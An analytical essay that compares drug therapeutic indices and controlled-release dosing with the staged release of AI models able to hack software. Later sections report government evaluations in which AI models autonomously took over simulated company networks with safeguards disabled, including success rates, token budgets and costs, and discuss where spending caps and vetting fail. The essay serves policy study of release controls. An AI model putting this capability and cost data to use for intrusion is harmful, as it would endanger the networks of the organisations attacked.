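# Therapeutic windows as a test for the staged release of AI capabilities

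## Drug doses and AI access: the ideas behind the comparison

Staged release means widening access to an AI model in steps, with a decision before each step. Developers use it for models that could do serious harm as well as good. Suppose a company has trained a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. A hospital's security team could use it to find and fix flaws in the hospital's network, but a criminal gang could use the same flaws to break in before they are fixed. The company can release the model to everyone, widen access in steps, or withhold it.

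Two companies faced this choice in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced a general release of such a model, with advanced cybersecurity work open at first only to a small group of testers. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI driven cyberattacks* reported that Anthropic did not plan to make its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available.

Pharmacists face a similar question when they decide whether to put a drug in a slow-release tablet. One consideration is the drug's therapeutic index, the ratio of the dose that harms to the dose that helps. KVV's *Selection of drug candidates for CDDS SM*, a set of teaching notes from an Indian university, lists a narrow therapeutic index among the traits that make a drug unsuitable for controlled release. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, likewise lists "a wide therapeutic range" as a requirement.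 Under the same rule, an AI company would widen access in steps only if the amount of access that does serious harm is much larger than the amount that does good. This is a proposal, and AI developers usually defend staged release on other grounds.

### Doses that help and doses that harm

A dose-response curve plots the dose of a drug on the horizontal axis, often on a logarithmic scale, and its effect on the vertical axis. Farinde, in *Dose-Response Relationships*, names three features that differ between drugs: potency (where the curve sits along the dose axis), maximal efficacy (the height at which it levels off) and slope (how much the response changes per unit of dose). The effect can be a change within one patient, such as a fall in blood pressure. To compare a drug's benefits with its harms, pharmacologists plot the share of a population that responds at each dose. Because people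 vary in sensitivity, the share helped by the drug rises gradually, from a few sensitive patients at a small dose to nearly everybody at a larger one.

StatPearls' *ED50* defines the ED50 as the dose that produces a specific effect in 50% of the people who take it. The TD50 is the dose that is toxic to 50%. Take an invented painkiller with an ED50 of 10 mg and a TD50 of 100 mg. Its therapeutic index is

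TD50 / ED50 = 100 mg / 10 mg = 10.

An index of two means that twice the dose that helps half of the patients will harm half of them (Gozzo, Caraci and Drago, 2022, *Bioequivalence, Drugs with Narrow Therapeutic Index and the Phenomenon of Biocreep*). According to Open Education Alberta's *Therapeutic index*, most drugs have an index of 100 or higher and several common ones are below 10, so the invented painkiller is riskier than most. Textbooks do not all calculate the index the same way. Farinde divides the minimum toxic concentration by the median effective one, which will usually give a lower number for the same drug.

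The therapeutic window is the range of doses, or blood concentrations, that help without unacceptable harm. The drug is likely to fail below that range and causes serious side effects above it. FDA's *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* gives the blood thinner warfarin and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine as examples of narrow-window drugs. Doctors often adjust the doses of such drugs in very small amounts and rely on the patient's laboratory results to keep the drug's level within the window.

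The therapeutic index has a weakness: a ratio of two medians leaves out the slopes of the curves. UC Davis' *Therapeutic Index* warns that it can mislead for this reason, and two versions of the painkiller show by how much. A common formula for the share of patients who respond at dose d is

share = dⁿ / (dⁿ + D50ⁿ)

where D50 is the median dose (the ED50 for benefit, the TD50 for harm) and n sets the steepness. Both versions have a steep benefit curve, with n = 8. Drug A has an equally steep harm curve. Drug B has a shallow one, with n = 2, because patients differ a great deal in how sensitive they are to its toxicity.

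| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| ED50 | 10 mg | 10 mg |
| TD50 | 100 mg | 100 mg |
| Therapeutic index (TD50/ED50) | 10 | 10 |
| ED99 (helps 99%) | 17.8 mg | 17.8 mg |
| TD1 (harms 1%) | 56.3 mg | 10.1 mg |
| TD1/ED99 | 3.2 | 0.57 |
| Share harmed at the ED99 | about 1 in a million | about 3 in 100 |

The two drugs have the same therapeutic index, but they are not equally safe. Toxicologists often use the ratio TD1/ED99 instead, called the margin of safety. If it is above 1, some dose helps 99% of patients while harming fewer than 1%. Drug A's ratio is well above 1, but Drug B harms 1% of patients at 10.1 mg, a dose that helps only about half.

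The window depends on judgement as well as on the curves. Suppose a doctor wants to help at least 90% of patients and will accept harm to no more than 1%. Drug A then has a window from about 13 mg to 56 mg, and drug B has none. If the disease is severe enough that the doctor will accept harm to up to 5%, drug B gains a window from about 13 mg to 23 mg.

### How a drug's level changes over time

The effect of a drug depends on its concentration where it acts, which changes by the hour. The half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of the drug. For most drugs, the body removes the drug at a rate proportional to the amount present, with a rate constant k, and the half-life is 0.693/k. StatPearls' *Elimination Half-Life of Drugs* reports that 94% to 97% of a drug is gone after four to five half-lives. Suppose the painkiller has a half-life of six hours, and a patient takes 10 mg every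 six hours and absorbs it at once. Just before the second dose, 5 mg remains, so the second dose raises the total to 15 mg. The third raises it to 17.5 mg, and the total after each later dose approaches 20 mg. Open Education Alberta's *Steady state concentration* calls the high point shortly after a dose the peak and the low point immediately before the next dose the trough. Here the peak settles at 20 mg and the trough at 10 mg. The patient is then at steady state, where the body removes as much between doses as each dose adds. Reaching it takes about four to five half-lives.

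If the patient takes the same daily total as a single 40 mg tablet, the level swings much more widely, from a peak of about 43 mg to a trough of under 3 mg. A sustained-release tablet gets round this by releasing its contents over hours or longer. One that released 40 mg at a perfectly even rate would hold the amount in the body near 14 mg all day. Manufacturers also call this extended, prolonged or controlled release, and NPS MedicineWise's *Oral extended release products* notes that the terms are generally interchangeable. The method suits drugs that leave the body fairly fast; JoVE gives a typical half-life of two to four hours. Pharmacy teachers rule out the method for narrow-window drugs largely because a faulty tablet can release its whole dose at once (dose dumping), although doctors do prescribe some of these drugs in slow-release form.

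### Forms of access to an AI model

In AI release, dose corresponds to exposure, which is how much of a capability reaches the world. It can be measured by the number of users, how much each person uses the capability, or how powerful the allowed uses are. Developers can control exposure in several ways.

The term *staged release* came into use in AI with GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months of 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the time between releases was meant for studying risks and letting researchers and the public adapt. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) similarly describes these intervals as time to watch for malicious use and research harms.

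*Vetted access* means that only people or organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked can use the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, for example, opened Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Vetting can change what users may do as well as how many there are. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with looser cybersecurity restrictions to defenders who had passed its checks.

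A *rate limit* caps how much one account may use a model in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives two purposes for these caps, reducing misuse and managing capacity. It distinguishes rate limits from spend limits, which cap an organisation's monthly bill.

*Safeguards* block some uses of a model for people who already have access to it. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filters that check its inputs and outputs, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts.

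A model has *open weights* if anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its output. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model itself: monitor use, impose rate limits, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy.

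### The proposed test

Under this test, a developer should widen access to a capability in steps only if the exposure at which it does substantial good is far below the exposure at which it does unacceptable harm. Only marginal risk counts as harm here. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. For example, releasing a model that can help with hacking adds little risk if criminals can already buy an equally good tool.

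Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the company with the hacking model can get most of the serious flaws in widely used software repaired by giving access to 50 well-chosen organisations. Suppose also that harm becomes unacceptable at about 5,000 organisations, because by then criminals will have got hold of some accounts. The ratio is 100, so the company can go from 50 organisations to 100 and then to 200, and even if it misjudges a step, it will still be far below the harmful level. If harm becomes unacceptable at 100 organisations instead, the ratio is two, and a single doubling reaches that level. The test would then rule out gradual widening, and the company would have to withhold the model, or hold access at a fixed level and watch it closely, much as doctors do with warfarin.

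Access to AI is usually tied to how dangerous a system is. Toh and Jain, for example, hold that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. The proposed test instead depends on the gap between the level of access that provides most of the benefit and the level that causes harm. A very dangerous capability could therefore pass if a little access provides most of the benefit, while a milder one could fail if its benefits and harms appear at the same level of access.

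The drug rule also needs one adjustment, because staged release involves a decision before every step, whereas nobody makes decisions about a sustained-release tablet once the patient has swallowed it. In that respect, staged release is closer to titration, the practice of raising a dose slowly.

The test rests on three assumptions that pharmacists can usually take for granted. One is that the dose is measurable. A pharmacist can weigh a drug in milligrams, and a laboratory can measure it in blood. Since the therapeutic index is a ratio, the helpful and harmful doses also have to be in the same unit. A developer who measures benefit by the number of organisations and harm by the number of requests to the model cannot compute that ratio.

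The test also assumes a dose below which harm is negligible, but a high therapeutic index does not prove that such a dose exists. Drug A has one, since at 17.8 mg it harms about one patient in a million. With a hypothetical third painkiller, the share of patients harmed rises from zero by half a percentage point per milligram. Its TD50 is still 100 mg, and with an ED50 of 10 mg its therapeutic index is still 10. Yet the dose that helps half of patients harms 5% of all patients, and even the smallest dose carries some risk.

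The remaining assumption is that someone can stop the treatment or restrict the access. A doctor who sees signs of poisoning can end the treatment, and the body will clear nearly all of a drug with a six-hour half-life in 24 to 30 hours. An AI developer can similarly suspend accounts, tighten safeguards or shut the model down, but only if it controls every copy in use.

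## Why narrow-window drugs are both barred from slow release and given that way

KVV's teaching notes, *Selection of drug candidates for CDDS*, rule out controlled release for drugs with a low therapeutic index, but add in the next line that keeping a drug's concentration within the therapeutic range can reduce its side effects. This second point favors controlled release, most strongly for drugs with a narrow range.

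Some clinical guidance follows that argument. Medical Algorithms, an online library of clinical calculators, reproduces a table of dosing schedules by the pharmacologists Rowland and Tozer. For drugs with a low index and a half-life of three to eight hours, they recommend one dose per half-life and advise doctors to consider controlled release. If the index is moderate or high, they allow up to three half-lives between doses and do not suggest controlled release. The narrow index that rules out slow release in the teaching notes is therefore a reason to consider it in this table.

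Both pieces of advice are sound because they address different problems. Rowland and Tozer's is about keeping a drug's level steady, and it assumes the tablet works. The teaching rule guards against dose dumping. Theophylline, an older asthma drug with a narrow therapeutic range and a short half-life, illustrates both.

### Keeping a short-lived drug inside its window

Suppose a patient takes the same dose every τ hours and the body absorbs each dose at once. The drug's level then halves once per half-life (t½) until the next dose, or τ/t½ times in all. At steady state, therefore,

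peak / trough = 2^(τ/t½)

The formula does not include dose size because a larger dose raises the peak and the trough in the same proportion. A doctor can therefore reduce the ratio only by giving doses more often or by slowing their absorption.

To keep the level inside the window, the ratio of peak to trough must not exceed the window ratio W, which is the highest acceptable concentration divided by the lowest effective one. The longest acceptable interval between doses is therefore

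τ = t½ × log₂ W

where log₂ W is the number of halvings between the top of the window and the bottom. Medical Algorithms' *Dosing interval for an oral drug* gives the equivalent formula 1.44 × t½ × ln W. The example drug in Open Education Alberta's *Repeated dosing calculations* has a half-life of 4.6 hours and concentration limits of 15 and 25 µg/L. Its window ratio is 1.67, so a patient would need a dose about every 3.4 hours.

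A wide window makes long gaps between doses tolerable. The antibiotic amoxicillin has a half-life of about one hour, yet patients commonly take it every eight hours. By the formula, its level falls by a factor of 256 between doses. The high peaks do little harm because the drug has low toxicity.

Theophylline allows much less freedom in dosing. Doctors have traditionally aimed for a concentration of 10 to 20 mg/L, which is a window ratio of 2, so the longest acceptable interval between doses is one half-life. In children, who clear the drug faster than adults, the half-life can be around four hours. A child would then need six doses a day, including some at night.

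Suppose the child instead takes 13 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours, and absorbs it at once. Theophylline spreads through a volume of about 0.5 litres per kilogram, so each dose raises the concentration by 13/0.5 = 26 mg/L. Twelve hours is three half-lives, so the level falls to one eighth of its peak before the next dose. The peak at steady state is

26 / (1 − 1/8) = 29.7 mg/L

and the trough is 3.7 mg/L. Changing the dose will not solve the problem. A dose small enough to keep the peak at 20 mg/L would give a trough of 2.5 mg/L, far too low to work. Real tablets take some time to dissolve, which lowers the peak a little, but with a typical absorption rate for an ordinary tablet the level would still swing between about 23 and 4 mg/L.

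Suppose the child takes the same dose in a slow-release tablet and absorbs about 15% of the remaining drug each hour. The level peaks at 14.4 mg/L about four hours after each dose and falls to 9.2 mg/L just before the next one. That trough is slightly too low, but an 8% larger dose would raise it to 10 mg/L and the peak to only 15.6 mg/L, so two slow-release doses a day are enough.

Drug companies use slow release for the same purpose. Thombre, a scientist at Pfizer, discusses experimental drugs whose high peak levels in the blood cause side effects that limit the dose (Thombre, 2005). Controlled release can be an alternative to abandoning such a drug. Thombre includes the therapeutic index among the properties to check at the start, but gives no minimum for it, although he gives numerical ranges for dose size and half-life.

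Doctors also give slow-release forms of tacrolimus, a narrow-index drug that prevents the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. The review *Pharmacokinetics of Different Tacrolimus Formulations in the Early Post-Liver Transplant Period* covers 17 studies of its prolonged-release form.

### When the whole load escapes at once

A slow-release tablet has to last longer than an ordinary one, so it usually contains more of the drug, which makes dose dumping more dangerous. Crushing or chewing a tablet can cause dumping, and fatty meals have caused it with a once-a-day theophylline product.

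If the child's next slow-release tablet releases its whole dose at once, the concentration jumps by 26 mg/L, from the trough of 9.2 mg/L to 35.2 mg/L. The table compares the 12 hours after this dose with the same period on the other two schedules.

| | Rapid dose | Slow-release tablet | Slow-release tablet that dumps its dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (mg/L) | 29.7 | 14.4 | 35.2 |
| Level 12 hours after the dose (mg/L) | 3.7 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
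| Hours above 20 mg/L | 2.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Hours below 10 mg/L | 5.7 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

The faulty tablet produces a higher peak than the rapid dose, because it adds its load to a higher starting level. It also leaves the child with too little of the drug several hours later. Even a partial failure could do harm, since the level passes 20 mg/L if about two fifths of the load escapes at once.

How wide must a window be to survive such a failure? Take a tablet that releases its contents at a perfectly even rate. At steady state the body removes one full load in each interval, and it removes a fraction 0.693/t½ of the drug present each hour. One load is therefore equal to 0.693 × τ/t½ times the amount normally in the body. If the doctor keeps the level at the very bottom of the window, dumping will not push it above the top as long as

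W ≥ 1 + 0.693 × τ/t½

This table compares that requirement with the one for rapid doses, for a drug with a half-life of four hours.

| Time between doses | Window ratio needed for rapid doses | Window ratio needed to survive dumping |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 hours | 4 | 2.4 |
| 12 hours | 8 | 3.1 |
| 24 hours | 64 | 5.2 |

With 12 hours between doses, a drug with a window ratio of 8 or more stays in its window even without slow release, though patients might still benefit from a steadier level. A drug with a ratio between 3.1 and 8 needs slow release to stay in its window, and stays there even if a tablet releases its whole dose at once. Such drugs are excellent candidates for slow release, and the teaching rule favours them. A drug with a ratio below 3.1, such as theophylline with a ratio of 2, also needs slow release but becomes dangerous if the tablet fails in this way.

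These thresholds are optimistic. Doctors usually aim for somewhere inside the window instead of its lower edge, which leaves less room above.

Another disadvantage of slow release, even when the tablet works properly, is that the unreleased drug is hard to remove once the tablet is swallowed. Four hours after a dose of slow-release theophylline, the child in the example has yet to absorb about 55% of it. If signs of poisoning appear then, stopping the next dose will not prevent the child from absorbing the drug already in the gut.

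The same problem complicates treatment for an overdose of Palladone, a slow-release capsule of the opioid painkiller hydromorphone. According to the capsule's label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2014), it can keep releasing the drug for up to 24 hours after a patient swallows it. An antidote may wear off sooner, so the label calls for at least 24 to 48 hours of monitoring. An infusion into a vein avoids this problem because a nurse can turn it off. Rowland and Tozer recommend infusions for narrow-index drugs with half-lives under three hours.

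### The withdrawal of Palladone

Palladone, a hydromorphone capsule, shows that a slow-release product can work well in normal use and still fail badly. FDA, the US drug regulator, approved it in 2004 for patients with persistent pain. Because hydromorphone can slow or stop breathing, the capsule was only for patients whose bodies had already adapted to opioids.

In one study, volunteers took either a 12 mg capsule once a day or a 3 mg ordinary tablet every six hours. According to the label, they absorbed the same total amount either way. With the capsule, drug levels had lower peaks and higher troughs, and fluctuated two to three times less. The drawback was that each capsule contained four ordinary doses.

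The ingredients that held those four doses back dissolve in alcohol. Kumar and Maheshwari (2025) explain in *Regulatory Expectations and Challenges in Alcohol-Induced Dose Dumping Studies* that the capsule used ethylcellulose and a methacrylate polymer to control release. Walden, Nicholls and colleagues (2007) report in *The Effect of Ethanol on the Release of Opioids from Oral Prolonged-Release* that laboratory tests showed faster release in stronger alcohol, which led the manufacturer to run a study in people.

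The study tested 24 healthy volunteers who had fasted and 24 who had eaten. Each took a 12 mg capsule on four occasions, with 240 mL of water or of a drink containing 4%, 20% or 40% alcohol. They also took naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, so researchers could measure high concentrations without poisoning anyone. Walden and colleagues report these results for the fasting group, compared with taking the capsule with water.

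| Alcohol in the drink | Average peak | Range of peaks | Average total absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.06 times | 0.73 to 1.96 | 1.00 times |
| 20% | 1.89 times | 0.76 to 5.72 | 0.96 times |
| 40% | 5.53 times | 0.77 to 15.8 | 1.26 times |

The strongest drink increased the total amount of drug absorbed by only 26%, but it raised the average peak more than fivefold. Most of the danger came from the speed of release, so measuring total exposure alone would have missed it. The effect also varied widely between people. One volunteer's peak rose almost 16-fold, while at least one other's did not rise at all. Food gave some protection. Among volunteers who had eaten, the average increase was 3.5-fold, according to the label.

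The 40% drink was an extreme test, equivalent to drinking about a third of a bottle of spirits in five minutes. A follow-up study found no effect when volunteers drank three hours before taking the capsule or four hours after. But the 4% drink, which contained less alcohol than a typical serving of beer, still nearly doubled the peak in some people.

Doctors had some warning before the product's withdrawal, because a March 2005 review in The Medical Letter had raised the possibility of a lethal release with alcohol, according to the publication's *In Brief* (2005). In July the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, suspended sales at FDA's request. The product had then been on sale for about six months, and FDA knew of no life-threatening reactions with alcohol, according to its *Suspended Marketing of Palladone (hydromorphone hydrochloride, extended release capsules)*.

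BioCentury's *Purdue withdraws Palladone* (2005) reports that, according to Purdue, doctors had prescribed the capsule to 11,500 patients. The label already warned against drinking alcohol, but the regulator asked Purdue to withdraw the drug because even the smallest capsule could cause serious or fatal reactions in some patients. The regulator acted on evidence of how much harm a failure could do, before anyone had reported such harm.

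The agency did not treat every slow-release opioid this way. In the same month, it asked the makers of two slow-release morphine products, Avinza and Kadian, only to strengthen their warnings. BioCentury's *Relatively worse* (2005) reported that neither the agency nor the companies would explain the difference, and suggested that the drugs' half-lives or release technologies might account for it.

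How well a slow-release opioid withstands alcohol seems to depend heavily on its release technology. EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, reviewed laboratory data on a hydromorphone tablet with a different release system. In 40% alcohol, its release rate rose only about 1.5-fold. Walden and colleagues tested nine other slow-release opioid products, and alcohol clearly sped up the initial release from just one. They estimated that this would raise the drug's peak level in patients by 15% to 30%. Some of these researchers worked for the drug company Mundipharma, but EMA's data also show that slow release need not fail in alcohol.

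Hydromorphone is an imperfect example of a narrow-window drug, because it is not among the usual examples and the dose a patient can tolerate depends heavily on previous opioid use. But Walden and colleagues group strong opioids with narrow-index drugs when discussing dose dumping, because both require careful dose adjustment.

### What regulators and doctors require

US regulations define a narrow therapeutic ratio as less than a twofold difference between the median lethal dose and the median effective dose, or between the lowest toxic and lowest effective concentrations in blood. The drug must also require careful dose adjustment and patient monitoring. If theophylline's range of 10 to 20 mg/L runs from its lowest effective to its lowest toxic concentration, its ratio is exactly two and it misses this definition. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports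 that several jurisdictions still include theophylline on their narrow-index lists, and argues that regulators should also consider how serious the consequences are when a patient's drug level leaves the window.

A narrow-index drug tends to produce fairly similar levels each time a patient takes the same dose, which makes it easier to control. FDA describes the variability within a patient as low to moderate, no more than 30%, and notes that doctors often change doses by less than 20% at a time. Such small adjustments would achieve little if the same dose produced very different levels from one week to the next.

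Regulators also limit how far a generic version may differ from the original. For most drugs, a manufacturer must show that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average exposures lies between 80% and 125%. For narrow-index drugs, the EMA narrows this range to 90.00–111.11% for total exposure. It applies the same narrower range to peak exposure when the peak is especially important for safety, effectiveness or monitoring.

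The narrower limits matter when patients switch between generics. The ordinary limits could allow one generic that delivers 85% of the original's exposure on average and another that delivers 118%. A patient whose theophylline level was 15 mg/L on the weaker product would reach 20.8 mg/L on the stronger one. The narrower limits could allow products that deliver 93% and 108%, and the same switch would then raise the level only to 17.4 mg/L.

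The United States and China also check consistency for selected narrow-index drugs. Volunteers take both the original and the generic more than once, so that researchers can compare how much each product varies within the same person. A generic with the right average can therefore fail if it varies too much. Regulators can also act after approval. Liu and colleagues describe a generic tacrolimus capsule that FDA stopped rating as equivalent to the original because later studies suggested it might produce higher peaks.

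Palladone's failure led regulators to pay more attention to alcohol when assessing slow-release products. Kumar and Maheshwari report that FDA recommends laboratory tests in up to 40% alcohol, while EMA tests up to 20%. Reaching 40% in a stomach that already holds 100 mL of fluid would take 240 mL of a drink containing 56% alcohol. They therefore consider the US test more relevant to deliberate abuse and the European one closer to accidental misuse. EMA generally does not accept a warning against alcohol as sufficient, and it expects manufacturers to reformulate a product that dumps its dose.

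Developers can also set separate limits for normal fluctuation and for extreme levels. *A phase 1, open-label, dose-escalation trial of oral TSR-011 in patients* describes plans for a controlled-release form of an experimental cancer drug. The average peak-to-trough ratio was to stay within 2.00, and no patient's measured concentration was to exceed 2,599.5 nmol/L. If a few tablets failed, a product could meet the average limit but still exceed the individual one.

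Once a patient is taking the drug, doctors rely on blood tests because the prescribed dose alone doesn't predict the drug's level in the blood well enough. In five studies of prolonged-release tacrolimus, trough levels on the first day after oral doses ranged from 2.38 to 9.97 ng/mL, a fourfold difference, although the doses differed only twofold. A doctor who sees a low or high trough can correct the next doses.

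Blood tests are much less useful against dose dumping. In the theophylline example, the level is above 20 mg/L for less than four hours. A routine test just before the next dose would show 5.7 mg/L, lower than the usual trough of 9.2 mg/L. A doctor who saw only that result might conclude that the child needed more theophylline. Monitoring can correct a dose that is slightly wrong for days, but protection against sudden release has to come mainly from the tablet's design and testing.

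### Consequences for the proposed test

Drug practice supports a stricter version of the test proposed for AI. When a drug has a narrow window, controlled release is more valuable, because uncontrolled doses would soon cause harm, but the control must also be more reliable.

In the earlier example, the hacking model's harm becomes unacceptable once 100 organisations have access. Holding access at 50 is safe only if a failure of that control would not raise the number to 100 or more. The company would need evidence about how likely failures are and how large they could be.

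A wide window would not remove the need for that evidence. If harm becomes unacceptable only at 5,000 organisations, the company has a hundredfold margin, but a failure that gave everyone the model would still exceed it. A tablet can release no more than the drug it contains, which in the theophylline example is about twice the amount normally in the body. But the access that an AI company holds back may be thousands of times greater than the access it has granted. The company should therefore compare the harmful level of exposure with both the level that does good and the level that the worst plausible failure would cause.

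## What would count as a dose of an AI capability

Exposure can be measured by the number of people with access, the amount each of them uses the model, and the strength of what the model will do for them. The first two are easy to count, but it is hard to know how much good or harm a given amount of either brings. The third has no obvious unit.

### The number of people with access

In pharmacology, the dose is the amount one patient takes, regardless of how many other people take the drug. If a million more people take it, more people suffer side effects, but the drug is no more dangerous for any one of them. A hacking model is different because its victims are mostly not its users, and each new user adds a little to the risk for everyone who runs a network. Antibiotics are a closer parallel than most drugs because wider use spreads resistant bacteria, even to people who never took antibiotics.

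The useful dose would be the number of users who can deliver most of the benefit, and the harmful dose would be the number at which misuse becomes unacceptable. Both depend heavily on who the users are. In the earlier example, 50 well-chosen organisations could get most of the serious flaws in widely used software repaired, while 50 businesses picked at random might repair hardly any. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software. They may use the model only for cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

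A count of users also doesn't measure how much work each user can do. AI models can now attack a simulated company network for hours without human help, so one user may be able to do work that used to take a team.

A developer also cannot find the harmful number of users by experiment, because it would have to keep adding users until some of them did serious harm. The harmful level of 5,000 organisations in the earlier example could therefore only be a judgement, whereas a drug's toxic dose can come from animal studies and closely watched trials.

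### Tokens and the success of attacks

The amount of use per person is easier to study because testers can vary it in a laboratory. The usual unit is the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how a model's success at hacking changes with the number of tokens it may use.

The results look much like a drug's dose-response curve. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from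 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

These were short exercises that each tested one skill. For longer attacks, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with weak defences. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows that the average number of completed steps rises with the token budget, up to the limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

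Whether this curve has a threshold depends on what counts as a response. Progress through the steps is gradual, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A budget below that was a safe dose for those models if harm begins only when an attacker controls the whole network, but the safe dose was much smaller if an attacker can do damage after ten steps.

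### The $168 attack

In December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from a much harder simulated network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrator control of the Windows computers in a fictional company's research division. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

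Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Every run of GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, so half of them had succeeded at a budget of about $168, which makes that median the counterpart of a drug's TD50.

A developer who wants to prevent attacks also needs to know the lower end of the curve. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median cost. Twelve runs are too few to find the budget at which one attack in a hundred succeeds, which is the counterpart of the TD1.

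Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The models only had to recover an administrator's credential, which falls well short of stealing data or shutting a company down.

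The $168 figure could be too high for other conditions. Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model might all improve the results. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more tokens. The $168 is therefore a sound measurement for the network and conditions tested, but only a rough guide to others.

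### Useful work in the same unit

To calculate an index, a developer also needs to know how many tokens useful work takes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models in medicine, software engineering, mathematics and general expert knowledge, using far larger token budgets than usual. It compares the results with AISI's data on hacking.

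On a set of difficult medical conversations, every model's score had levelled off by 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million added only 0.3 points out of 100. On a test of changes to real software, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. On the short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Suppose that 30 million tokens, the smallest budget that was enough to take over The Last Ones, is the harmful dose. For a medical conversation, the ratio of the harmful dose to the useful one is

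30,000,000 / 16,000 ≈ 1,900.

This window is very wide. A doctor who held 100 such conversations a day would use at most 1.6 million tokens, about one-nineteenth of the harmful dose. A daily cap of 2 million tokens would barely inconvenience the doctor, but an attacker could evade it by spreading the work over several days or accounts.

The ratio may be as low as 1.9 for the software test, since models needed up to 16 million tokens to get nearly all of the benefit. It is probably even lower for finding security flaws, because the defender and the attacker begin with the same search, but the defender has to find most of the flaws and the attacker may need only one.

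Some evidence suggests that extra tokens matter less than the hacking results imply. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every release period studied. The hacking data partly fit this pattern. On The Last Ones, two of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined had stopped improving by 100 million tokens. One was the weakest, which had probably reached the limit of its skill, and the other was a version of Claude Mythos Preview that already completed most of the steps.

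MIRI also estimates that a model trained with a tenth as much computing power as another needs roughly 25 times as much computing power when it is used to match the other's performance. A token cap that is safe for one model may therefore be far too high for one trained with more computing power.

Money is a less reliable unit than tokens because prices differ so much between models. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. At those prices, $50 would buy about 59 million tokens from Opus and 4.2 billion from DeepSeek. The cheaper tokens may achieve less, but an attacker could afford many more failed attempts.

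### Why a spending cap would stop useful work first

A legitimate project at GitHub, the software-hosting company, shows how badly a spending cap can separate good uses from bad ones. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), Engineer's Codex described how GitHub rewrote the software that runs its coding agent in about three and a half months, with an AI bill of about $120,000. The ratio of the attack's cost to the rewrite's is

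$168 / $120,000 = 0.0014.

The rewrite cost about 700 times as much as the median attack. A cap of $168 would have stopped the rewrite after about 0.14% of its spending but still let through about half of the attacks. To stop all 12 attacks, the cap would have to be below about $50.

A cap on daily spending has the same problem. With a limit of $100 a day, the median attack would take two days instead of 15 hours, while the rewrite would take 1,200 days, or more than three years.

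The comparison does not depend much on the artificial conditions of AISI's test. If safeguards, a security team and a fairer starting point made the attack 100 times as expensive, it would cost $16,800, still a seventh of the price of the rewrite. But those changes might also make the attack fail at any price, in which case its cost would be irrelevant.

Spending caps can still be useful. The rewrite is an unusually large project, and most people's useful work costs far less, so a cap of $20 a day would leave many of them unaffected. A developer could also give a higher cap to a company it has checked, such as GitHub, though it would then be separating good users from bad mainly by vetting them.

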